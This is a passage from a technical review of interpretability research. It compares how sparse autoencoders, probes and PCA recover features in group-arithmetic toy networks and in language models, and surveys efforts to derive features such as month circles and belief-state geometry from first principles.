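No one knows the correct features for a language model as a whole, so researchers rely on general scores. Korznikov and colleagues checked four of these scores on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, by comparing ordinary SAEs with versions that could hardly learn. One version kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, and another kept its encoder fixed at random values. In a third, called soft-frozen, each dictionary direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

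The ordinary SAEs did only slightly better than the baselines overall. A language model's ratings of how interpretable the columns were averaged 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the baselines. The scores were 0.72 and 0.69 for finding a concept in a single column, and 0.72 and 0.73 for editing one fact about a subject without disturbing others. Only the difference in variance explained was larger, at 0.85 against 0.79.

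These baselines are less random than they sound. A soft-frozen direction can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to it, so it has considerable room to learn. The versions with a completely fixed part explained only 58% and 60% of the variance. Fixed directions also lowered the fact-editing score, to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74. But on the single-column test, completely random directions matched a trained SAE at 0.70. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of columns, some will correlate with any concept by chance.

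Makelov and colleagues ran a similar control on their sentence task, where an SAE with fixed random directions did significantly worse than a trained one. The test with a specific right answer separated learned directions from random ones better than a general score did. This supports using tests with known answers of any kind, including group networks, but it doesn't show that the four kinds would rank methods in the same order.

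### How the features are supposed to differ

| | Group features | Language-model features, as researchers usually assume |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few, such as five planes in the modulo-113 transformer | Many more than the model has dimensions |
| Activity | Active on nearly every input | Active on few inputs |
| Shape | Planes, or larger blocks such as the 16 dimensions of a four-dimensional irrep | Mostly single directions |
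| Frequency | All about equally common | A few common, most rare |
| Relations | Separate, uncorrelated subspaces | Overlapping directions, correlations and hierarchies |
| Inputs | A finite table | Too many to list |

Much of the right-hand column is a hypothesis. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on every layer of a Llama model, lists four of its assumptions: activations split into independent features, each feature is a direction, few features are active at a time, and there are more features than dimensions, which is known as superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when features were often active, but stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon, when they were rarely active.

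SAEs trained on real models can't easily confirm these assumptions, because SAEs impose some of them by design. If an SAE uses 64 of its 16,384 columns for every input, its columns are active on 0.39% of inputs on average, whatever the network's own features are like.

### A method that relies on sparsity

An SAE would probably fail to recover the waves derived for a modular-addition network and still work on many features of language. In the modulo-113 embedding, a lookup table of residues lowers the L1 penalty by 65%, because all five frequencies are active on every input. Features of text can be much sparser. SAEs trained on small transformers have found columns for legal terminology and for DNA sequences. Suppose each is active on 0.5% of tokens, independently of the other, with a coefficient of 1. Together they add an average of 0.01 per token to the penalty. A third column for "legal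 DNA text" would lower the penalty by 0.59 whenever both are active, which happens once in 40,000 tokens. The average reduction is only 0.15%, so the penalty gives the SAE almost no incentive to merge them.

The excuse doesn't apply to every feature of language, though. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "golden retriever", which is active only when "dog" is. For tokens where both are active, a merged column lowers the penalty by 29%, so the incentive that produces the lookup table is still present, though weaker. Earlier work had already found that SAEs handle hierarchical features badly. The failure on group networks is therefore informative about the parts of a language model where features regularly occur together.

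### A method that relies on symmetry

PCA easily finds the waves of a modular-addition network, but it may do worse on a language model. One reason it works on modular addition is that every number is equally common, which makes waves of different frequencies uncorrelated, whereas some words are much more common than others. Suppose that in addition modulo 7 the number a appeared in proportion to 1/(a + 1), roughly the way word frequencies fall off. The correlation between the cosines of frequencies 1 and 2 would rise from 0 to 0.38. Because PCA returns directions along which the activations are uncorrelated, it would have to mix the two frequencies, even if the network stored each one in its own plane.

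Other methods need the complete list of inputs. The kernel Lin used has one row for every possible input, or 841 rows for addition modulo 29. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even two-token inputs number 2.5 billion.

A method could also use the symmetry directly, by averaging its measurements over all shifts of the inputs. On modular addition this would always return clean waves. Language models have no equivalent shift that works on every word, since an operation that turns "Tuesday" into "Wednesday" does nothing sensible to "carburettor". The method might therefore succeed only on the few cyclic concepts that language models store on circles, such as the months.

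### Features that change with the seed

Group networks that differ only in their random seed learn different key frequencies. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network can also learn different features if their seeds differ. Chanin cites an earlier finding that only about 30% of features recur between such runs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a column as reappearing if another SAE had a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average reappearance rate was about 75%. Many columns reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. The unstable columns were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Deleting them made little difference to GPT-2's predictions.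 Yet the subspace they spanned was much the same from run to run, which suggests that the SAEs learned different axes for the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they knew that the planted features shared a small subspace.

A derived feature is a clear case of a subspace without preferred axes, and a rough calculation shows how much the count of stable columns depends on the subspace's dimension. Suppose an SAE covers the plane of one frequency with four evenly spaced columns. If another SAE does the same with its four columns rotated by any angle, each column of the first lies within 45° of a column of the second. The cosine of 45° is 0.707, which is high enough for all four to count as reappearing. Now suppose that in the 16-dimensional block of a four-dimensional irrep of S5, an SAE has a column for each of 16 perpendicular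 axes and its negative. If a second SAE used the same arrangement with a random rotation, a given column would have a match only about 3% of the time. By Gerasimov and colleagues' definition, the columns for the plane would be stable and those for the block unstable, although the network uses both features. The axes in real SAEs won't be completely random, since the L1 penalty is lower for some than for others, but anyone who discards unstable columns risks discarding the larger irreps first.

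Whether a feature counts as recovered can depend on the training seed. In *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, Tajfar and Tajfar (2026) trained small dictionaries on planted features with three seeds. At the usual threshold, 55% of the features counted as recovered with some seeds and as missed with others, but the average similarity between each true feature and its best match varied by at most 0.0054. A test on group networks should therefore train several SAEs on each network and report the average overlap with the predicted subspace and how much it varies.

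### How much should a failure or a pass count?

The best argument for testing on group networks is that a failure there needs an explanation. If a method gives the wrong answer on a network with only 12,769 possible inputs, its defenders have to say which property of the network caused the failure. Others can then change that property to test the explanation.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where the correct solution gives each feature its own dimension. When the features were active only 1% of the time, about 82% of them appeared to share dimensions. This happened because rare features had appeared in too few training batches, and the networks needed longer training. The error could be recognized only because the correct solution was known. In a language model, where researchers expect features to share dimensions,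 the same result would have looked like real superposition.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a stronger claim for planted features. Their data satisfy the assumptions behind SAEs by construction, so an SAE that fails on them is very unlikely to work on a language model. This argument doesn't apply to SAEs on group networks, whose features violate the sparsity assumption.

The failure does carry over to probes, which assume nothing about sparsity. A noise-free linear probe can read every frequency from the modulo-113 embedding because there are fewer residues than dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models have 4,096 dimensions, so for the same reason a probe fitted and scored on the same 1,000 number words could usually read any property of them, including a random one. Similarly, any network in which the u/2 terms of ReLU cancel will pass the absolute-value test that once seemed to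 support the coset explanation.

The best argument against extending results on group networks to language models is that group tasks are perfectly symmetric and language isn't. Researchers can derive the features of group tasks because of this symmetry, which also makes the networks unrepresentative. A researcher who chose among methods by their results on group networks would tend to pick those that exploit symmetry, and testing on more group networks wouldn't help.

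Even very similar tests can give different results. A popular SAE score tests whether deleting columns removes a spurious correlation. Chanin measured how well this score tracked the true quality of SAEs on planted features, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variations of a single design. Those variations are much more alike than a group network and a language model are.

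At least one study has directly checked whether results on compiled networks transfer to language models. Khan and colleagues ran their agents on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, which other researchers had already analysed. One agent explained eight of the ten components correctly, and another explained six correctly and three partly. These results are encouraging, but they cover one circuit for a task with a tidy algorithm, and the published analysis could have been in the agents' training data.

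On balance, a method's success on a group network is weak evidence that it works on language models, especially if the method uses the group's symmetry. A failure is strong evidence that the method will also fail on language models if its cause is present there too, as with probes that have more dimensions than words. If the method fails because every feature is always active, the failure is weak evidence about how it handles rare features.

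### Networks between the two

Researchers could narrow the gap between group networks and language models by changing one property of the group task at a time. They have already run several such experiments, though mostly to study grokking.

One change is to train the same network on several tasks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that learned modular addition, subtraction and multiplication together. It generalised on all three, but only with more than the 30% of examples that had been enough for a single task. Multiplication was the slowest. The Fourier patterns of the different operations coexisted in the weights, and addition and subtraction shared a pattern in the output scores, although separate networks had solved them quite differently. An answer key based on single-task networks would therefore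 have been partly wrong. Mallinar and colleagues trained a kernel machine on x + y and x² + y² modulo 61 at the same time, and it learned them in two separate jumps, x + y first.

Three tasks are too few to make features rare. With 100 tasks and five frequencies each, the features would occupy 500 planes, or 1,000 dimensions, and each input would use ten of those dimensions. A 128-dimensional embedding could fit them only by overlapping them, so they would be sparse and superposed but still come from a known list. The tasks would need to involve different groups, because a network trained on 100 copies of addition modulo 113 could reuse one set of waves for all of them. No theorem covers a network trained on 100 different tasks, so researchers would have to check by ablation that the expected planes were there.

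Another change is to train on some pairs of numbers more often than others, which would be closer to language. Kunin and colleagues have varied the strength of the frequencies in the input encoding, but they still trained on every pair equally often. The imbalance would also break the shift symmetry that the theorems rely on, so a researcher could measure how quickly the derived features stop describing the network well as it grows.

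In the experiment closest to text, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026, *Assign and Add*) hid addition modulo 59 inside sequences such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?". The sequences use 12 variable names, and random padding prevents the network from relying on fixed positions. A two-layer transformer learned to look up the variables in its attention layers and to add in its final MLP. The inputs to the MLP's neurons matched the predicted sum of two cosines almost perfectly. The same MLP handled numbers that appeared directly and numbers that came from variables. When Exoo and colleagues ran this part of the network alone, it got 99.94% of all sums right. They analysed one training run in detail.

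They also varied how common each kind of sequence was. Unless sequences with two variables were at least about a fifth as common as plain sums, the network didn't learn to handle all of them within 30,000 steps. So the derived waves still appeared when the training data included variables, padding and unequal amounts of each kind of sequence, and when the network also had to learn something no group theorem describes. Exoo and colleagues didn't run an SAE on this network, but it would be a good place to test one. Most of the 12 variables are absent from any given sequence, so a researcher could check in one network whether an SAE finds the rare variables and misses the waves.

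## Whether language-model features could be derived from first principles

If theory could predict a language model's features, researchers could test their methods on the language model itself instead of generalizing from results on a network that adds numbers. The derivations for group networks relied on four ingredients. Language has rough counterparts to some of them, and several teams have used these to predict features for particular kinds of words or text.

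### Four ingredients of the group derivation

Predicting features from group theory relies on four ingredients. The first is an exact symmetry. For example, adding 1 to both a and the answer leaves the table for addition modulo 113 unchanged. The second is a data distribution that researchers can write down in full, such as the multiplication table with every entry equally common. The third is a training objective that the group Fourier transform splits into one part per irrep, so theorists can compare irreps one at a time. The fourth is a version of training simple enough to solve, such as training from vanishingly small weights.

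The closest match in language is a word-embedding model such as word2vec, which learns one vector per word from how often words occur near each other.

| Ingredient | Word-embedding models | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact symmetry | Approximate, for sets of words such as the months | Approximate, and context can disturb it |
| Known data distribution | Unknown, but researchers can count pairs of words | Unknown, and predictions depend on long contexts |
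| Loss that splits | Yes, along the eigenvectors of a matrix of word-pair statistics | No known way to split it |
| Solvable training | Yes, for close relatives of word2vec | Only in idealised limits |

The data distribution is the hardest gap to fill. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) points out that a general kind of mathematical model can describe any distribution over sequences of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). But nobody can write down the model for English, and *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) notes that people wouldn't need language models if they could.

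The theory of training is also incomplete. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by fourteen researchers, describes two main families of solvable model. Deep linear networks have complicated training but compute only linear functions. Kernel methods compute nonlinear functions, but in their standard form training doesn't change their features. The paper lists finding a general solvable model with both complicated training and nonlinear functions as an open problem.

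A derivation for language therefore has to use measured statistics in place of a known distribution. The 56 candidate frequencies for addition modulo 113 follow from the task alone, without any training examples. The arrangement of the months in a language model follows, at best, from the task together with counts taken from text. Both sets of features count as derived, since researchers can specify them before looking at the trained weights. But with measured statistics, researchers do much of the work of finding the features by analyzing the corpus instead of the network.

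### Circles for weekdays, months and numbers

Researchers found circular features in language models before anyone derived them from first principles. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2025) defines when a feature needs more than one dimension. A two-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation, its two parts vary independently or are never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, and different dog breeds might never be active together. Points on a circle meet neither condition, because one coordinate restricts the other.

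Engels et al. expected an SAE to cover a circle with many similar columns, for the same reason that it tends towards a lookup table in modular addition. They turned this into a search method by grouping dictionary columns that pointed in similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and examining the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found separate circles for the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for weekdays and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component corresponded to how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape was closer to a cone.

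SAEs can therefore help to find circles in language models if researchers read the columns in groups. The evidence that the search works without human help is weaker. Two numerical tests of irreducibility ranked the three circles near the top of the GPT-2 groups, but the researchers had already picked out those circles by eye.

They also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the circles are the basic unit these models use to add days and months. Feucht and colleagues found instead that Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about months by ordinary addition. The two Llama models are different versions, so both results may hold. Deriving the circle wouldn't show how a model uses it, just as predicting the planes for modular addition didn't show whether a model used the clock or the pizza algorithm.

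Group theory comes closer to a prediction for numbers. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so computing it is addition modulo 10. The nontrivial frequencies for that group are 1 to 5, which correspond to waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Feucht and colleagues found waves in Llama with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which are all on this list. Marchetti and colleagues cite several other reports of Fourier features in large pretrained models that do arithmetic. But the list depends on people writing numbers in base ten, and no theorem shows that a language model must learn these waves.

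### Deriving the circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle of months from how often words occur together. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur near each other. They work with a matrix M whose entries are

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)).

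The matrix M has an entry for each pair of words, which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance. In 2025, Karkada and colleagues showed that models like word2vec learn the top eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. Researchers can therefore use word counts to calculate what such a model will learn, without training it.

The 2026 derivation adds the assumption that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. March and May, for example, have the same relationship as August and October. This makes the months' part of M a circulant matrix, whose eigenvectors are Fourier waves. Each frequency gives a cosine and a sine, which together place the months on a circle. These waves are the irreps of addition modulo 12.

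The theory also predicts which frequencies have the most variance. Karkada and colleagues found that the entries of M for months fall off roughly exponentially with the time between them, at a rate they fitted to the data. Suppose, for illustration, that an entry falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for every three months of separation. The formula then gives the once-a-year wave 2.9 times the variance of the twice-a-year wave and 5.6 times that of the three-times-a-year wave. The once-a-year plane holds 56% of the variance among the months, so a plot of the top two principal components shows a circle. The group theorems alone don't give this ranking, which depends on the statistics of the data. In modular addition with one-hot inputs, all the frequencies tie, and the ones a network keeps depend on the random seed.

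The predicted shapes matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activations of a large language model. For historical years, which don't wrap around, the theory gives an open curve whose waves have non-integer frequencies. US states aren't evenly spaced, so there is no formula for them. But a matrix based only on the distances between states gave slow waves across the map, and these resembled the waves in the trained models.

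Others had already reported the circles, so matching them is weaker evidence than predicting something new. Two new predictions held up in the Wikipedia embeddings. Plotting any two principal components of the years against each other should give a Lissajous figure, and it did. The theory also predicts that a linear probe can read the year even if no single direction stores it, because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. A successful probe for the year is therefore poor evidence of a "year direction". For a one-dimensional concept such as time, doubling the number of components should roughly halve the probe's squared error, and the measured errors followed this rule.

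Karkada and colleagues removed every entry for a pair of months from the matrix. Word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months on a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", which has other meanings). They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season, such as "ski" and "beach". The eigenvalues for the season grow with the number of seasonal words, while the experiment changed only 144 entries. They could reconstruct the circle from a set of seasonal words, but not from the number words "one" to "seventeen".

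The theory predicts the shape of a concept that someone already has in mind, so a person still has to choose the twelve month names, put them in order and check that the symmetry holds. Without that step, a researcher can still predict everything a word-embedding model will learn by computing the eigenvectors of the whole matrix, but the result is a long list of unnamed columns of numbers. The predictions are also principal components, which would give PCA an unfair advantage in any test based on them. Finally, the proofs cover word embeddings, in which each word has a fixed vector. In a language model, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the months form a better circle from layer to layer, and the theory doesn't explain that.

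### Beliefs about a hidden process

Another line of work starts from what any good predictor has to keep track of. A hidden Markov model generates text by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a token at each step. Someone who knows the model but sees only the tokens can use Bayes' rule to keep a running probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state. If T⁽ˣ⁾ is the matrix of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from one state to another, and η is the starting belief, then the belief after tokens x₁, …, xₜ is

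η T⁽ˣ¹⁾ ⋯ T⁽ˣᵗ⁾, divided by the sum of its entries.

Suppose the hidden state is A or B. State A emits "x" 80% of the time, B emits it 20% of the time, and the state changes with probability 0.1 after each token. The belief that the state is A starts at 0.5, then rises to 0.74 after one "x" and 0.84 after a second. The belief is a point on a line segment when there are two states and a point in a triangle when there are three. In the triangle, the set of points that token sequences can reach may be a fractal.

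Researchers can compute this set of belief states before training any network. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports training a transformer on the output of a three-state process called Mess3. When projected onto a plane, the transformer's activations closely resembled the predicted fractal. The prediction assumes that the network learns to predict well and stores beliefs linearly, but it doesn't require a theory of training.

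The theory doesn't always predict a single representation. Shai and colleagues combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden space, into one stream of 432 ordinary tokens. A network could track all 243 joint combinations in 242 dimensions, or each process separately in 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. Both allow perfect prediction. The trained transformer needed 11 dimensions for 95% of its variance, where the joint form would have needed 135, and the processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When added noise made the separate form less accurate, the networks still learned it first and moved away from it only later in training. Group theory similarly lists the possible irreps, and experiments are needed to find which ones a network uses.

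Five processes invented by researchers are very different from English. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies six pretrained language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each model received 20,000 tokens of output from a hidden Markov model, written as a string of letters, and the paper tests whether the model's activations represented the belief state. The experiments covered 40 processes, chosen so that the language models could predict them well. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

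Those probes had up to 4,096 dimensions and only 1,000 training positions, so they could have fitted any training data, but the researchers scored them on 4,000 other positions. Shuffled or random beliefs gave R² values near zero. Other controls were less reassuring. When each input token depended only on the previous one, or on none, probes still recovered beliefs computed from the last few tokens surprisingly well. The extra accuracy on real sequences was smaller, though it varied across processes roughly as the theory predicts. For Mess3, beliefs and next-token probabilities carry the same information, so linear probes cannot show which of them a model stores.

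Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief in the activations with a different one. In the last third of the layers, this changed the model's next prediction to the one the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. They note that next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief and could be causing the effect. The experiments are good evidence that language models build these structures when a prompt contains such a process, but they don't show that the models use them to read ordinary text.

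Jerpelea tried to get closer to ordinary text by planting a hidden variable in documents written by a language model. The model wrote 400,000 documents while one of eight unrelated SAE directions steered it at every token. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new 110-million-parameter transformer, trained only on these documents, tracked the variable. A probe identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew the full process.

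Jerpelea also tested whether the eight states lay on a ring inside the new model. At first they seemed to, but the ring could have come from activations that still carried traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea restricted the analysis to text before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the top two principal components. A ring-shaped pattern still explained 38% of the variance among the eight average activations, but this is only modestly more than the 29% expected if the variance were spread evenly, since the pattern fills two of seven dimensions. The better evidence for a ring is that the true order of the states fit better than all 2,519 other ways of arranging them on a ring, while in two control models it ranked in the middle.

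The hidden variables behind real language aren't known in advance, so researchers have to search for them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups SAE columns and looks for triangles and higher-dimensional simplices. In a pretrained language model, only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. It is still unknown whether models hold beliefs of this kind about things like the type of discourse or the grammatical role of a word.

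### From groups to automata to grammars

The belief formula multiplies one matrix per token, much as the group composition task multiplies one matrix ρ(g) per group element. This similarity suggests that predictions from group theory could be extended towards language, first to finite automata and then to grammars.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads symbols. If every symbol rearranges the states, the rearrangements generate a group, and tracking the state is sequential group composition. Most automata also have symbols that erase information. For example, if a light switch has the commands "toggle", "on" and "off", nobody can tell after "on" what its previous state was. The classical Krohn–Rhodes theorem shows that simple groups and resets like these are enough to build every finite automaton. Shai and colleagues compare their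 separate subspaces to earlier findings that transformers can use such decompositions.

Fourier analysis doesn't work for the resets. The switch's state can be written as (1, 0) for on and (0, 1) for off. The "on" command sends every state to (1, 0), and "off" sends every state to (0, 1). Both commands send the vector (1, −1) to zero, so they preserve the line along it. If the commands formed a group, they would also preserve a second line, and the representation would split in two. Here there is no second line, because "on" sends every vector to a multiple of (1, 0) and "off" sends every vector to a multiple of (0, 1). A network that tracks the switch therefore can't have one independent feature per irrep.

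Length is another obstacle. Marchetti and colleagues show that the width a two-layer network needs grows exponentially with the number of elements it multiplies. They construct recurrent networks that multiply the elements one at a time, and deeper networks that combine neighbouring pairs, where the number of layers grows only logarithmically with length. Their theorems about the order of learning cover the two-layer case. Grammars with nested clauses also require unbounded memory, which no finite automaton has. The route therefore has a clear starting point and some known intermediate steps, but features have been derived only for its first stage.

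### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead assume that features exist and ask what follows. They suppose that the activation vector for any text x is f(x) = Az(x), where A is a dictionary of directions and z(x) is a list of nonnegative coefficients, at most K of them nonzero. They also assume that different sparse combinations of these directions give clearly different vectors. If every combination of K features occurs with enough variety, the dictionary is unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features, and a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K active features on some input.

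They also prove that an SAE that is too small, or trained on limited text, should recover the features most common in its training data. A larger SAE should recover those and more. To test this, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 columns on two large embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 columns had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for PCA. Some broad features disappeared as SAEs grew, then returned in still larger ones. The theory predicts this, contrary to the usual view that features keep splitting.

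These results make the instability of SAE features seem less hopeless. But the theory predicts only which features will persist, not what they represent, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model has a feature for sarcasm still has to train an SAE and inspect its features.

The features are also unique only relative to the assumed form, so a proof of uniqueness doesn't guarantee that they are the ones in the network's algorithm. In an idealised embedding for addition modulo 113 with five equal frequencies, the lookup table has one active column per residue (K = 1) and satisfies the conditions of the theorem, so it is the unique efficient dictionary. A dictionary of sines and cosines violates the conditions because it contains opposite columns that cancel. The atoms of this embedding, in the sense of Peng and colleagues, are therefore the 113 residues, although the rest of the network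 computes with five waves.

The assumption that active features occur in varied combinations is also strong for language. Levine notes that classical uniqueness results require these combinations to be well spread, but features in real networks tend to occur together. His open problems include determining when an SAE recovers the true directions and when it merges features that often occur together.

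### Can anyone derive a feature with a meaning?

Months and numbers have an order that makes them easy to treat mathematically, but features for sarcasm, legal language or an intention to deceive have no such order. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about theory, concede that functions with semantic meaning are hard to describe mathematically. They observe that people invented deep learning because nobody could write down a function that tells dogs from cats using the pixels of an image. Some features also depend on a company's choices. A chatbot's tendency to refuse requests comes largely from training on examples of how its developers want it to behave, so a derivation would need those examples.

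The best reply is that a derivation needs a concept's statistics, not its definition. Word counts were enough for the word-embedding models, which were never given a definition of a season. Korchinski and colleagues had earlier explained the analogy "king − man + woman = queen" in a similar way, from word statistics that depend on several weakly correlated yes-or-no attributes. That analogy involves gender, a concept with meaning that doesn't lie on a circle or number line.

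Evidence that different networks learn similar representations supports this reply. Simon and colleagues review studies in which the activations of language models and image models grew more alike as the models improved. If networks with different architectures converge, the cause is probably in their data, where researchers can measure it. But Simon and colleagues also warn that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Levine describes a theoretical version of the argument, based on Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents. Their work gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other. Whether human language meets these conditions is unknown.

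The arguments against deriving features concern derivation from the task alone, while those in favor concern prediction from measured statistics, so they conflict less than they seem to. The arguments against look decisive for any feature with a meaning, since the task of predicting the next word contains no information about which words there are. Prediction from measured statistics has largely succeeded for word embeddings, but naming the predicted features remains unsolved. To predict the direction for deception from a corpus, a researcher would have to collect deceptive passages and compare their statistics with those of honest ones. This would differ little from training a probe, except that the labels would apply to text and not to activations.

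### If derivations come to cover many features

If theorists eventually predict a large share of a language model's features from its training data, researchers could run every test that group networks now allow on the language model. They could count how many predicted features an SAE recovers and measure how often a probe "finds" a property that the theory excludes. They would need SAEs only to describe the features the theory did not predict.

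Researchers who want a predictive theory of learning hope to derive language-model features from first principles. Simon and colleagues call this theory "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics, and interpretability to biology. They want it to state when common assumptions hold, such as that features are directions and that few are active at once. A formal definition of a feature is one of ten problems they expect theorists to solve within a decade. Part of their answer to the objection that AI systems will understand themselves before people do is that human oversight of AI would still need a theory people can follow.

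They hope for a theory suited to realistic networks and expect it to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. A transformer trained on 3,830 sums is such a case, so the theory may not cover the group networks for which derivations work now.

Even full coverage would leave the algorithms open, as the three rival explanations of the S5 networks show.

### If they cover a few islands

Current evidence best fits a middle outcome, in which theory covers dates, numbers, places and perhaps simple attributes such as gender, but little else. Each of these areas could provide a small test in a real language model. A researcher could train several SAEs on one model, group their columns as Engels and colleagues did, and score how well each SAE recovers the predicted planes for months and weekdays. Shuffled orders would provide a null baseline, as in Jerpelea's experiment. Seven days can be arranged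 on a ring in 360 ways and twelve months in almost 20 million, so even the weekday test could reach a p-value below 0.003.

The same SAE designs could be run on modular addition. If the designs that do best on months also do best there, results on group networks would deserve more weight than they do now. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, though existing methods would suffice.

Islands would be especially useful to researchers who treat explanations as statistical estimates, each with an uncertainty and rival explanations to test it against. *Dead Salmons*, which compared trained networks with random ones, argues for this view. Islands would let researchers measure how often a method is wrong on a real model, but the error rate would apply only to similar features. Months and years are ordered, common in text and easy to name, so a method that is right about them 95% of the time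 could be right about deception only half the time.

The months are a counterexample to the strongest version of the view that there are no unique features to find. Hu and colleagues argue that an SAE's features are one of several possible ways to divide up a network's activity, and that researchers should treat the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. For the months, word statistics determine the plane of the once-a-year wave, so anyone who measures them will get the same plane. The axes within the plane are arbitrary, however, so the subspace is probably the right thing to look for, as it was for the unstable SAE features in GPT-2.

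### If they cover none

Derivations might also work only for calendar words and arithmetic, and these might matter little for how models behave. Researchers would then have to judge an explanation by what it lets them do.

One option is to use compact proofs, which don't require a list of true features. But even for S5, they gave a useful guarantee for only about half the networks. A language model has many more steps at which errors can compound, and it has no finite table of inputs to cover.

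The other option is to judge features by their usefulness. Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have recently divided into an ambitious camp, which wants full explanations, and a pragmatic camp, which wants interventions that work in particular cases. A pragmatist can ignore whether a direction is the true feature for refusal as long as changing it turns refusal on or off. This standard is easy to apply and protects against explanations that merely sound good, but an intervention can work in the cases tested for reasons that don't hold elsewhere.

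Another option is to build networks whose features are easier to find. Levine lists this as an open problem and suggests a simple first version, which is to measure how much performance a toy network with planted features must lose to keep the features' directions well apart. Developers could then decide whether having known features to check interpretability methods against is worth that loss.
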